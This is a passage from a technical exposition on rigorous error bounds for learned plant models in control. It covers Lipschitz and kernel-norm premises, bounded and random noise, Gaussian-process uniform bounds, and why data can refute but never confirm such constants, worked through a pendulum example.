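|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

For the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²), the right-hand side is at most √2·B‖x − x′‖, so any function with RKHS norm at most B is Lipschitz with constant √2·B. If the mesh has fill distance h′, the allowance is (√2·B + L_g)h′.

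### What the stronger premise does for the pendulum

The squared-exponential kernel does not suit the pendulum because sin θ has infinite norm in its space, even on a short interval. Any function in that space has a unique analytic extension to the whole line, and the extension must be square-integrable, which sin θ is not. A periodic kernel such as k(θ, θ′) = exp(cos(θ − θ′) − 1) works better for angles. Its expansion in sines and cosines contains the term 0.416 sin θ sin θ′. The squared norm of sin θ is the reciprocal of that coefficient, 2.40, so the gravity term 9.81 sin θ has norm 9.81√2.40 ≈ 15.2.

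Suppose the engineer measures at ω = 0, where there is no friction, and assumes B = 20. With 8 evenly spaced angles, the interpolant's squared norm is about 231.4, and the power function reaches its maximum of 0.0536 midway between samples. The error is at most 0.0536 × √(400 − 231.4) = 0.70. With 16 angles, it is at most 0.004. For the midpoint of the Lipschitz envelopes with L = 10, the bounds are 3.9 with 8 angles and 2.0 with 16. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes 12 angles under the kernel assumption and 315 under the Lipschitz assumption.

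The advantage comes from the plants that the norm bound excludes, not from a tighter limit on the slope. For this kernel, B = 20 guarantees only a Lipschitz constant of 20, twice the one assumed before. But the norm bound also limits ripples that the data cannot reveal, such as one proportional to sin 8θ, which is zero at all 16 angles. Its amplitude can be at most 0.0054, since a larger ripple would by itself have a norm above 20. The kernel premise also excludes the pendulum with a rubber stop, whatever the value of B, because functions in this space have no jumps in slope.

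### Measurements with bounded noise

Now suppose that each measurement is yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + wᵢ, where the noise wᵢ never exceeds a known limit w in size. The interpolant of the noisy values can be a poor model, because it reproduces the noise. Maddalena and colleagues therefore bound the errors of two smoother kernel models. One is kernel ridge regression, which has the same formula as the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with noisy data:

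μ_λ(x) = k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹y,

where I is the identity matrix and a larger λ gives a smoother model. The other is a form of support vector regression, which takes the function of smallest norm that stays within w of every measurement.

Both bounds have three terms. The first is the noise-free bound, adjusted because the engineer does not know the norm of the interpolant through the true values. The second is the most that the noise could shift the interpolant at x, which equals w times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of K⁻¹k(X, x). The third is the distance between the chosen model and the interpolant of the noisy data.

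The second term can grow when new samples arrive. In a one-dimensional test by Maddalena and colleagues, increasing the samples from 20 to 100 cut the average widths of the two intervals from 1.20 and 1.35 to 0.73 and 0.74, but widened both intervals at the ends of the domain. The engineer can keep both the old and the new interval, since the plant lies in their intersection. Sample placement also affected the bound. In two dimensions, the average error bound was 2.10 with 625 samples on a grid and 3.60 with 625 random samples. Adding 44 samples on the boundary to the random ones reduced the average to 2.66.

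Adding three separate worst cases is pessimistic, because a single noise sequence cannot usually produce all three. In *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021) instead look for the largest value f(x) of any function that has norm at most B and lies within w of every measurement. This search over functions reduces to a finite-dimensional search over their values at x and at the sampled points. Replacing a candidate with the smallest-norm function that has the same values at those points changes neither f(x) nor the fit, and cannot raise the norm. The reduced problem is convex, and its optimal value is the exact upper limit. A second problem gives the lower limit.

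This method also uses repeated measurements. If two readings at the same state differ by 2w, the true value must lie halfway between them. Scharnhorst and colleagues compared the intervals along one line through the domain of a two-dimensional test function, with 100 samples and w = 1. With samples on a grid, the average width was 8.93 for the optimal interval and 21.13 for the three-term bound. With random samples, the averages were 18.96 and 34.62, respectively. The two-dimensional test functions in both papers contain polynomial terms, which have infinite norm under the squared-exponential kernel used there, for the same reason as the sine. The widths show how the formulas behave, but these functions violate the finite-norm assumption behind the bounds.

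Computing the bound requires solving two optimisation problems for every x. Stopping the maximisation early gives a value below the true upper limit, which is not a safe bound. Scharnhorst and colleagues also derive the dual problem, a minimisation that approaches the same limit from above, so stopping it early gives a valid but wider interval.

### One adjustable noise parameter

*Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) obtains an optimal bound using the standard Gaussian-process regression formulas. It assumes that the total energy of the noise is limited, Σ wᵢ² ≤ W², and allows the noise to be biased or correlated. Noise whose magnitude never exceeds w also satisfies this assumption, with W² = Nw² for N samples.

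The plant and the noise then have separate limits, ‖f‖² ≤ B² and Σ wᵢ² ≤ W². For any positive number λ, dividing the second by λ and adding it to the first gives a single limit:

‖f‖² + Σ wᵢ²/λ ≤ B² + W²/λ.

Every pair of plant and noise that meets the two separate limits also meets the combined one, so a bound based on the combined limit is valid, if perhaps too wide. It also has a closed form:

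f(x) ≤ μ_λ(x) + β_λσ_λ(x), with β_λ² = B² + W²/λ − yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

where σ_λ is the posterior standard deviation, computed with K + λI in place of K. The lower limit has a minus sign in front of β_λ. The first two terms of the scaling factor add up to the largest combined norm that the premises allow, and the last term subtracts the least that is needed to explain the data. If there is no noise and λ approaches zero, the power-function bound returns.

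The parameter λ is free, although it looks like a noise variance. It sets the weight of noise energy relative to the plant's norm. Every positive λ gives a valid upper limit, and Lahr and colleagues prove that the smallest of these limits is the exact one. Computing the exact limit at x therefore means minimising over λ alone. The best λ generally varies with x and differs between the upper and lower limits.

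Suppose the reading of 0.6 in the worked example could be wrong by up to 0.1, with B = 1. At x = 1, the upper limit is smallest at λ = 0.64 and the lower limit is highest at λ = 0.12. These two limits give the exact interval, −0.621 to 0.989, compared with −0.523 to 0.965 without noise. Setting λ to 0.1² = 0.01, as if it were the noise variance, also gives a valid interval, −0.974 to 1.412, but it is almost 50% wider than the exact one.

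*Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to plants with several outputs and to several noise limits at once. Each limit j has its own size Wⱼ and parameter λⱼ, and the term W²/λ in the scaling factor becomes the sum of Wⱼ²/λⱼ. With one limit per measurement, minimising over all the parameters gives the optimal bound of Scharnhorst and colleagues. Two earlier closed-form bounds are the same formula with fixed parameters, λ = w² in one and λ = Nw² in the other, which is why they are wider than necessary.

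The 2026 paper compares the methods on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The unknown function maps the tilt angle to two components of residual acceleration, and wind disturbs the measurements. The wind can be eight times as strong horizontally as vertically, so an ellipse describes its limits well. The older methods, including a closed-form bound that Reed and colleagues published in 2025, accept only a single limit for all measurements, which has to cover the strongest wind.

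In the table, "excess" is the average amount by which a bound exceeds the optimal one, scaled by the uncertainty without data. Times are averages in seconds.

| Method | Noise limit | Excess, 100 points | Time, 100 points | Excess, 1,000 points | Time, 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full convex problem | ellipse | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 302.84 |
| Full convex problem | single | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 34.19 |
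| Algorithm of Scharnhorst and colleagues | single | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 2.68 |
| Closed form of Reed and colleagues | single | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Minimisation over λ, 100 steps | ellipse | 0.00 | 1.46 | 0.15 | 5.10 |
| Minimisation over λ, 100 steps | single | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 1.07 |

With 100 points, a better description of the wind removes an excess of about 0.22 that optimisation cannot remove under the single limit. With 1,000 points, the minimisation over λ has not converged after 100 steps, but its bound is still valid. More than 95 per cent of the best parameters are then infinite, so the corresponding noise limits have no effect on the bound at that x. The algorithm of Scharnhorst and colleagues comes close to the new method here, in about half the time.

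The comparison measures how tight the bounds are when the smoothness assumption holds exactly. Lahr and colleagues generated the unknown function from the kernel, scaled it to norm 1 and gave every method the norm bound B = 1. For a real quadrotor, the norm is not known in advance.

### High-probability bounds for random noise

Worst-case noise can push every measurement in the same direction, so averaging many readings does not remove it. If the noise is random with mean zero, averaging does help, and an engineer can accept a small failure probability δ in exchange for a narrower band. The high-probability bounds start from a split of the error. The model μ_λ(x) is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights α = (K + λI)⁻¹k(X, x), so

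f(x) − μ_λ(x) = [f(x) − Σ αᵢf(xᵢ)] − Σ αᵢwᵢ.

The bracket contains no noise. It is the inner product of f with k(·, x) − Σ αᵢk(·, xᵢ), so it is at most B times the norm of that function, which is

σ̃(x) = √(σ_λ(x)² − λ Σ αᵢ²).

At least one plant with norm B has exactly this error even when every measurement is perfect. Assumptions about the noise can reduce only the last sum. The published bounds limit that sum in different ways, but all of them require B for the bracketed term.

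The first came in 2010 from Srinivas, Krause and colleagues, in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. After t measurements, the band reaches β_tσ_λ(x) on either side of the model. For bounded noise, the factor is

β_t = √(2B² + 300 I_t ln³(t/δ)).

Here I_t is the maximum information gain, the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/λ) over all placements of t samples. The constants are large, so with B = 1, δ = 0.01, t = 100 and an information gain of 5, β_t is about 1,080.

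Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, reduced the factor to

β_t = B + R √(2(I_(t−1) + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

They assume sub-Gaussian noise, which means roughly that large values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. This covers normal noise and bounded noise with mean zero. Their proof extends an earlier inequality by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, as *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) recounts. The maximum information gain is still awkward to use because it depends on the most informative samples the engineer could have taken, and for many kernels only its growth rate is known.

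Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, replaced it with a determinant that the engineer computes from the actual samples. A slightly better version follows from an older thesis, Abbasi-Yadkori (2012), in *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems*:

β_t = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The two agree when λ is at most 1. Fiedler and colleagues point out in their later paper on safe optimisation that the thesis result has seen little use. Their displayed formula for it counts the logarithm of the determinant twice, which makes the band wider but still valid. They use the form given here in the lines below that formula.

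For the reading of 0.6, with R = 0.1, λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, this formula gives β = 1.31 for B = 1 and 2.31 for B = 2. The model predicts 0.110 at x = 1, and the band extends 1.27 on either side for B = 1 and 2.24 for B = 2. With so little data the band is useless, since a norm of at most 1 already keeps the plant between −1 and 1 everywhere. Lahr and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in simulations with up to 1,000 samples. When data were scarce, their worst-case bounds were much tighter than a 99 per cent bound of this kind, but they stopped improving after a certain number of samples, while the 99 per cent bound kept shrinking. This advantage of the 99 per cent bound depends on the noise being independent with mean zero. If the sensor has a constant offset, more readings narrow the band around a wrong value.

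Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, relax the noise premise much further. They use the split directly, so the error bound is

Bσ̃(x) + η(x),

where η(x) limits the noise sum. They derive η for sub-Gaussian noise, for bounded noise, for noise with heavier, exponential tails, and for noise about which the engineer knows only a limit on the variance. For sub-Gaussian noise they also allow correlation between measurements.

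A weaker noise assumption makes η larger. The proof covers D with a fine mesh and bounds the noise sum at all mesh points at once, adding a small term for the gaps between them. With 1,000 mesh points and a fixed set of samples, the main multiplier in η at δ = 0.01 is 5.1 for sub-Gaussian noise and 447 if only the variance is known. At δ = 0.0001, the multipliers are 5.9 and 4,472. The first term of the error bound is Bσ̃(x) in every case, so B is still needed with a perfect sensor, even though η can then be set to zero.

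## Treating the plant as a random draw from a Gaussian process

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, replace the norm bound B with the assumption that the plant is a random function drawn from the Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance k. They also assume that the measurement noise is independent and normal. Given the samples, the plant's value at any x then has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x).

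At a single chosen point x, a 99 per cent interval extends 2.58σ(x) on either side of the mean. An error bound has to hold at every point of D at once, which is harder to establish.

### From one point to the whole domain

Imagine a grid of M points over D, fine enough that every x lies within a distance τ of a grid point. A normal variable lies more than β standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−β²/2). The probability that this happens at one or more grid points is at most the sum of the M separate probabilities (the union bound). Setting that sum equal to δ gives

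β = √(2 ln(M/δ)).

Now take any x in D and its nearest grid point x′. As in the Lipschitz derivation, the error at x splits into three parts:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − μ(x′)| + |μ(x′) − μ(x)|.

The first part is at most L_f·τ. The last is at most L_μ·τ, where L_μ is a Lipschitz constant of the posterior mean. The middle part is at most βσ(x′), and σ(x′) exceeds σ(x) by at most ω, the largest change in the posterior standard deviation over a distance τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, every x in D satisfies

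|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) + (L_f + L_μ)τ + βω.

The kernel and the samples determine L_μ and ω. β depends on the grid only through the logarithm of its number of points, so there is no need to evaluate anything on the grid. In their first simulation, Lederer and colleagues use a 10 by 8 domain with δ = 0.01 and a grid spacing of τ = 10⁻⁸. The grid has about 8 × 10¹⁷ points, yet β is only 9.6. With a spacing of 0.01, β would be 6.0.

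At τ = 10⁻⁸, even a Lipschitz constant of 1,000 adds only 0.00001 to the bound. The term βω shrinks more slowly, only with the square root of τ. With the simulation's 81 samples and noise variance of 0.01, and the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²), this term can reach 0.11 under the formula. Reducing τ to 10⁻¹² lowers it to 0.0013 and raises β to 11.3.

The bound still needs L_f. Lederer and colleagues note that it can often be obtained from simplified physics, and they treat it as known in their second simulation, of a robot arm with two joints. Otherwise they derive it from the prior. The partial derivatives of a random draw are also draws from Gaussian processes, whose kernels are second derivatives of k. For each coordinate, they bound the average size of the largest slope on D, then add √(2 ln(2d/δ_L)) times the slope's standard deviation to allow for chance. Here d is the dimension of D and δ_L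 is the probability that the resulting Lipschitz constant is too small.

This constant is very loose. For the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²) on an interval of length 1, the formula gives 62.7 at δ_L = 0.01, but a calculation based on the expected number of times the slope crosses a given level shows that about 4.3 is enough. Lederer and colleagues found that their constant was 10 to 100 times too large. The excess matters little when the constant is multiplied by 10⁻⁸, but it would make the bound e + (L_f + L_g)h useless, where h is the distance to a real measurement.

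The two failure probabilities add up to 2 per cent, so the simulation's guarantee holds with 98 per cent probability. The researchers chose the simulated plant, 1 − sin x₁ + 1/(1 + exp(−x₂)), rather than drawing it from the prior, so the simulation illustrates the controller but cannot test that probability.

### Why a random draw has infinite norm

A series expansion of the kernel shows why random draws lie outside its RKHS. Kanagawa and colleagues write

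k(x, x′) = Σ λᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′),

where the φᵢ are orthogonal functions, called eigenfunctions, and the λᵢ are positive weights that fall towards zero. For the pendulum's periodic kernel, exp(cos(θ − θ′) − 1), the eigenfunctions are 1, cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on. The weights are 0.466 for the constant, 0.416 for each function of frequency 1, 0.100 for frequency 2 and 0.016 for frequency 3.

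A function in the RKHS has the form

f = Σ aᵢ√λᵢ φᵢ, with ‖f‖² = Σ aᵢ² finite.

A random draw has the same form with random coefficients,

F = Σ Zᵢ√λᵢ φᵢ,

where the Zᵢ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum of the first m values of Zᵢ² is close to m when m is large, so the full sum is infinite whenever the kernel has infinitely many eigenfunctions. In a draw from the pendulum's kernel, the sin 8θ term has a typical amplitude of 0.00027, too small to see on a plot. On average it adds as much to the squared norm as the sin θ term, whose typical amplitude is 0.64.

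Kanagawa and colleagues warn that one common version of this argument is not a proof. That version relies on the average squared norm of the sum of the first m terms being m, but these partial sums converge to the draw in a weaker sense than the RKHS norm requires. Recovering each Zᵢ from the draw, by integrating the draw against φᵢ, closes the gap. If the draw were in the RKHS, the squares of the Zᵢ would have a finite sum, which has probability zero.

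Kallianpur proved the general result in 1970. Karvonen (2026) recounts in *Gaussian Processes with Sample Paths in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* that it led Driscoll to ask whether some other RKHS contains the draws. Take a second kernel with the same eigenfunctions but larger weights γᵢ. A draw's squared norm in the second kernel's space averages Σ λᵢ/γᵢ. If this sum is finite, the draw lies in that space with probability one, and if it is infinite, with probability zero. Driscoll's theorem of 1973, which Lukić and Beder generalised in 2001, rules out any other probability. With γᵢ = √λᵢ, the average for the pendulum's kernel is 3.0.

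Draws from a Gaussian process are somewhat rougher than the functions in its kernel's RKHS, by an amount that depends on the kernel. For Matérn kernels, a family with adjustable smoothness, draws have d/2 fewer derivatives than the RKHS functions, where d is the input dimension, so they have three fewer in six dimensions. For the squared-exponential kernel, the difference is slight, and draws are infinitely differentiable.

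Neither the norm bound nor the random-draw assumption implies the other. The pendulum's gravity term, 9.81 sin θ, has norm 15.2 and so satisfies the bound with B = 20, but the set of all functions with finite norm has probability zero under the prior. A draw from the prior therefore almost surely violates the bound, however large B is. A theorem proved under one assumption does not automatically hold under the other.

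The difference also appears when an engineer fits the kernel's scale, commonly by replacing k with s²k and choosing the s that makes the data most probable. For N exact samples, this gives s² = yᵀK⁻¹y/N. If the plant is a draw from the Gaussian process with covariance k, the numerator averages N and the estimate settles near 1. For the gravity term, the numerator cannot exceed the squared norm, 231.4, so the estimate is 14.5 with 16 evenly spaced angles, 3.6 with 64, and keeps falling towards zero as more are added. *Scale estimation and rate-unbiasedness for Gaussian processes under smoothness misspecification* (2021) connects this to Driscoll's theorem. The estimate falls on average as 1/N, or faster, exactly when the random function lies in the RKHS of the fitted kernel.

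### When the length scales are unknown

Both kinds of bound assume that the kernel is correct, including its length scales. Engineers usually pick the length scales that make the data most probable. With few samples, short and long length scales can make the data about equally probable, and a length scale that is too long makes σ too small away from the samples.

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, assume that the length scales are also random. The length scales follow a distribution called a hyperprior, and the plant is a draw from the Gaussian process with those length scales. The engineer uses Bayes' rule to combine the hyperprior with the data, then picks lower limits ϑ′ and upper limits ϑ″ that enclose the true length scales with probability 1 − δ.

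Shorter length scales mean more uncertainty between samples. For a broad class of kernels, Capone and colleagues prove that no length scales between the limits give a posterior standard deviation larger than q times the one for ϑ′, where q² is the product of the ratios ϑᵢ″/ϑᵢ′. If the engineer uses any length scales between the limits to compute the posterior mean, its error is at most

q(β + 2‖y‖/σₙ) σ_ϑ′(x),

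where σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise and β is the largest multiplier needed for any length scales between the limits. The term 2‖y‖/σₙ allows for the difference between the posterior means that different length scales produce. If the bound for known length scales fails with probability ρ, this one holds with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ρ).

The multiplier can be very large. Suppose two length scales are each known to within a factor of two, so that q = 2, and there are 100 readings of size about 1 with σₙ = 0.1. Then 2‖y‖/σₙ is 200 and the multiplier exceeds 400. Capone and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical value is very high, and they use √2 for every method in their experiments. The experiments therefore test the cautious choice of length scales, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the plotted bands.

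That choice helped in every comparison, though not always enough. On measurements from a robot arm with 21 inputs and 10,000 training samples, 1 per cent of the test values fell outside the cautious band and 97 per cent outside the standard one. On Boston house prices with 450 samples, the figures were 35 and 48 per cent. A well-calibrated normal band of this width would miss about 16 per cent, although noise in the test values accounts for some of the misses. In a simulation of a one-joint arm with a motor, where the dynamics were learned from ten samples, the controller met its tracking target with the cautious band but not with the standard one.

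The hyperprior is also an assumption. If it gives zero probability to the true length scales, so will the posterior, however much data is collected. Capone and colleagues suggest basing the hyperprior on beliefs about the plant, such as Lipschitz continuity, and mostly use uniform distributions over wide ranges. For the two largest robot data sets, they centre it on the length scales that fit the data best, so it depends on the data, although the theorem requires it to be independent.

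### Whether a probability over plants is a guarantee

Lederer and colleagues argue that the norm of an unknown dynamical system is hard to verify, whereas a Gaussian process already comes with a prior. They also object that the older norm-based bounds exclude normally distributed noise and rely on the maximum information gain. Newer norm-based bounds, such as that of Fiedler and colleagues, have neither limitation, but the norm bound B is still hard to find. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge this and leave systematic methods for deriving such a bound from engineering knowledge to future work.

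The prior still requires such a number. With exact samples, the norm-based bound is at most Bσ(x), while the random-plant bound is close to βσ(x) on a fine grid. Rescaling the kernel from k to s²k multiplies σ by s, so βs takes the place of B. The grid determines β, but the engineer must supply s or estimate it from the data. For the pendulum with s = 1, the gravity term would need a coefficient 15.2 standard deviations from zero, which has almost no probability under the prior.

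Smoother kernels reduce the range of plants covered under both premises. The RKHS shrinks, so norm bounds cover fewer plants, which is another argument for the random-plant premise, but the draws get smoother too. Lederer and colleagues describe the draws from a squared-exponential kernel as filling the space of continuous functions. These draws can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function, but Kanagawa and colleagues show that each one is infinitely differentiable. Both premises therefore exclude the pendulum with a rubber stop, whose acceleration has a kink. The random-plant premise has the greatest advantage over a norm bound with rough kernels in high dimensions, where the draws have several fewer derivatives than the RKHS functions.

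Capone and colleagues make a better argument, which is that a hyperprior lets the data narrow down the length scales in a principled way. They see no direct counterpart to this when the plant is fixed, and call it "a strong argument in favor of employing a Bayesian perspective". Fiedler and colleagues agree that their theorem requires knowing the correct kernel in advance, and they call the treatment of fitted length scales an open question. Their partial answer concerns mismatched kernels, which a later section covers.

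A robust controller works for every plant in a given set, so critics argue that the engineer has to know that the real plant is in the set. A 99 per cent guarantee over random plants does not establish this, since the engineer's plant may be among the other 1 per cent. Fiedler and colleagues insist that the plant is "just some deterministic function" and that only the noise is random. Wenzel and colleagues similarly argued in 2026 that a fixed but unknown function is often the more appropriate model for learning-based control.

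This objection is weaker for a manufacturer that builds thousands of similar arms and has measured enough of them to know how they vary. The 1 per cent is then the share of arms for which the bound fails, and the manufacturer can decide whether that is acceptable. For a single machine with no such population, the prior expresses the engineer's belief, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that belief is.

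Scampicchio and colleagues, in their 2025 review of Gaussian processes in predictive control, see difficulties with both approaches and do not choose one overall. They call bounding the norm largely unsolved and consider it challenging to know the right prior, though calibration methods may help. They recommend non-Bayesian bounds where an application requires robust safety guarantees. They add that controllers based on sampled trajectories can guarantee constraint satisfaction only if the real plant exactly follows the Gaussian process the engineer identified.

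Even this review mixes the two kinds of probability in one place. It writes the norm-based bounds of Srinivas, Chowdhury and Fiedler as probabilities under the posterior Gaussian process, but in the theorems the plant is fixed and the probability is over the noise. Read literally, the review's formula applies a norm-based multiplier to random plants, almost all of which have infinite norm.

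## Why samples can refute a constant but never confirm it

Every bound so far depends on a number that the engineer has to supply, whether it is L_f, B or the scale of a prior. Samples from the machine can show that a proposed constant is too small but never that it is large enough, and the proof takes only a few lines.

Take any procedure that turns exact samples into a model g and a claimed error bound ε. Pick a state x₀ in D that is not among the samples, and a radius r smaller than the distance from x₀ to the nearest sample. Then add a tent-shaped bump to the plant:

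b(x) = A · max(0, 1 − ‖x − x₀‖/r).

The bump has height A at x₀ and is zero at every sample, so f and f + b produce identical data. The procedure therefore returns the same g and ε for both. But the two plants differ by A at x₀, so g differs from at least one of them by A/2 or more there. If A exceeds 2ε, the bound is false for at least one plant, and the engineer cannot tell from the samples which plant they have.

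Adding a bump that is zero at the samples can also raise the constants without changing the data. Between the edge of the bump and its top, f + b changes by at least A − L_f·r over a distance r, so its Lipschitz constant is at least A/r − L_f. For the RKHS norm, we can use the kernel residual at x₀ as the bump, because it is zero at the samples and belongs to the space. Adding t times the residual to f gives a plant whose norm is at least tP(x₀) − ‖f‖, which grows without limit as t increases.

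Assuming that the plant is "smooth" helps only if the assumption comes with a numerical limit. A bump can be infinitely differentiable, and so is the residual of the squared-exponential kernel. Sullivan, McKerns and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification for Legacy Data Observations of Lipschitz Functions*, also require the assumption to restrict the function's value at each point, which a limit on average steepness may not do. In three dimensions, a bump of height A and radius r has slope A/r over a volume proportional to r³. Its total squared slope is proportional to A²r, so a narrow enough bump of any height satisfies any limit on that total.

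Sullivan and colleagues also consider a machine that fails when some output falls to zero or below. Suppose all the recorded outputs are well above zero and nobody can collect more. Without further assumptions, the only rigorous upper limit on the failure probability is 1. A Lipschitz constant alone usually leaves it at 1, because the machine may always operate in states where the constant doesn't rule out failure. Sullivan and colleagues get a useful limit by combining the constant with knowledge of the average output.

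### A notch in the pivot

A detent is a notch that holds a moving part lightly in place, like the clicks of a rotary switch. Suppose the pendulum's pivot has one at the bottom, where a spring-loaded ball pulls the rod towards θ = 0 whenever the rod is within 0.04 radians (2.3 degrees) of it. The detent adds

−20 sin(πθ/0.04) for |θ| ≤ 0.04

to the acceleration and nothing elsewhere.

The grid of 64 angles by 41 velocities has samples at θ = ±0.0499 and none in between, so all 2,624 readings are the same with and without the notch. With L_f = L_g = 10 and a perfect fit, the formula e + (L_f + L_g)h gives ε = 1.41. This bound holds for the pendulum without the notch. But the real pendulum has the notch, its Lipschitz constant is about 1,581, and the network's error at θ = 0.02 is at least 18.6.

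An error of this size changes what the pendulum does. After a push to 1 radian per second from rest at the bottom, the smooth pendulum swings out about 18 degrees, ignoring friction, while the real rod stays in the notch.

Doubling the resolution in angle does not reveal the notch either. A grid of 127 angles adds a sample at θ = 0, but there the ball sits in the centre of the notch and exerts no sideways force. With 253 angles, two samples land off-centre in the notch and the engineer finds it, but the same grid would still have missed a notch half as wide.

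### Lower limits that only rise

The largest slope between two samples, max |yᵢ − yⱼ|/‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, is a lower bound on L_f, because the plant itself changed that much between those two states. On the grid of 64 angles it is 9.81, with or without the notch. Further samples can raise this slope but not lower it, since the old pairs stay in the comparison. It gets close to L_f only if some samples land where the plant is steepest.

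The interpolant's norm is likewise a lower bound on the plant's norm, because no function through the samples has a smaller one. Adding samples gives the interpolant more points to fit, so its norm can only rise or stay the same.

For the pendulum's gravity term with the periodic kernel, samples at θ = 0 and θ = π both return zero, so the first interpolant has norm 0. The norm rises to 14.9 with four evenly spaced angles and to 15.2, the correct value, with eight, and it stays there with sixteen. If the plant also had a ripple sin 8θ of amplitude 1, all sixteen readings would be the same, so the estimate would still be 15.2, but the true norm would be about 3,700.

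Even a careful extrapolation from such a sequence can underestimate the true norm. Wenzel and colleagues fit a curve to the rising norms to estimate an upper limit, and they write that the estimate always lay above the true norm where they could check it. But their table shows an estimate of 4.49873 and a true norm of 4.49880 for sin 2πx with the roughest of their three kernels. The difference is trivial in practice, but it shows that the extrapolated value is not a guaranteed upper bound.

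With noisy readings, even the lower limit holds only with some probability. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, considers simulations with normally distributed noise and looks for the smallest constant a function can have while staying plausibly close to the averaged outputs. Despite the title, the proof concerns a lower confidence limit. The true constant lies above this limit with probability at least 1 − α, and the limit approaches the true constant as the number of sampled inputs grows. Keslin says an upper limit is impossible unless the user samples every input, but suggests a large α so that the estimate overshoots more often. A large α would not have helped detect the notch, because it raises the estimate at most to the steepest slope between the averaged readings, and the notch doesn't affect any of those slopes.

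Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, describes the general pattern for probability densities. A lower confidence limit for a quantity can be found by taking its smallest value among all the distributions close enough to the data to be plausible. For a quantity such as roughness, the largest value over the same set is useless as an upper limit, because the set includes distributions with arbitrarily sharp bumps.

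### The consistency test

A lower limit is enough to reject a constant. Milanese and Novara turned this into a test in 2002, in *Set Membership Estimation of Nonlinear Regressions*. The engineer proposes a Lipschitz constant L and a noise limit δ, then checks at every sample k that the upper envelope does not fall below the lowest value the reading allows:

minᵢ (yᵢ + δ + L‖xₖ − xᵢ‖) ≥ yₖ − δ.

If the inequality fails at any sample, no function satisfies both limits and fits the data, so L or δ is too small. If it holds strictly at all of them, at least one such function exists. (Equality leaves the matter open because Milanese and Novara require a continuous gradient.)

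Passing the test shows only that some function with the constant L fits the samples. For exact data, this follows from McShane's extension theorem, which Sullivan and colleagues use. The readings from the notched pendulum pass with L = 10 because the acceleration of a pendulum without a notch has that constant and fits them.

The inequality amounts to requiring |yᵢ − yⱼ| ≤ L‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ + 2δ for every pair of samples. The smallest constant that passes is therefore the largest value of

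(|yᵢ − yⱼ| − 2δ)/‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖,

or zero if all these values are negative. This means that the data test L and δ jointly. For example, the pendulum's readings of 0 at θ = 0 and −4.703 at θ = 0.5 rule out L = 8 if they are exact, but with δ = 0.5 they rule out only constants below 7.41. *Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) lets the noise term also absorb errors that arise because the plant is not Lipschitz at all. A jump smaller than 2δ can then pass the test however densely the engineer samples.

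*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) extends the quotient to uncertain inputs by adding twice the input error to the denominator. The formula does not subtract the disturbance that also acts on the plant, so when the disturbance is large, the quotient can exceed the true constant and is then no longer a lower bound on it.

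Jin and colleagues mainly use the envelopes to decide whether a newly observed trajectory could have come from a system known only through earlier data. They point out that the method can rule out a trajectory but cannot confirm that it came from the system. Ruling one out also depends on L, because if L is too small, the envelopes are too narrow, and the engineer may conclude that the trajectory came from a different system when the real problem is the constant.

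Milanese and Novara applied the test to a water heater, with 2,000 readings taken three seconds apart and a noise limit of half a degree. The smallest constant that passed was 1.1. They used 1.49, which is 35 per cent higher, and described the choice as "cautious". For the residual of a neural network model of the same heater, the smallest constant that passed was 0.15 and they used 0.26, which is 73 per cent higher. Both margins may well be sensible, but the test does not determine how large they should be.

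Milanese and Novara follow a common convention in calling assumptions that pass "validated", although they say in the same passage that data can only invalidate them. "Not falsified" is the safer description, because future data may refute assumptions that present data have validated, as Milanese and Novara warn in their 2004 lecture slides, citing the philosopher Karl Popper.

### Whether the plant is in the space at all

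The other half of the RKHS premise is that the plant belongs to the space. Wenzel and colleagues show that a function belongs if and only if a single number bounds the norms of its interpolants for all finite sets of samples. An engineer has only finitely many of these norms, and each is finite, so samples can neither confirm nor refute that the plant belongs.

Such a record of norms cannot establish whether the plant belongs to the space. The latest interpolant belongs to the space and fits all the data, so the plant may belong to it too. But the plant may also lie outside. With a smooth kernel such as the pendulum's, adding a tent-shaped bump between the samples to a function in the space takes the function out of the space without changing any of the norms. Data can refute a particular value of B, but can neither refute nor confirm that some finite B exists.

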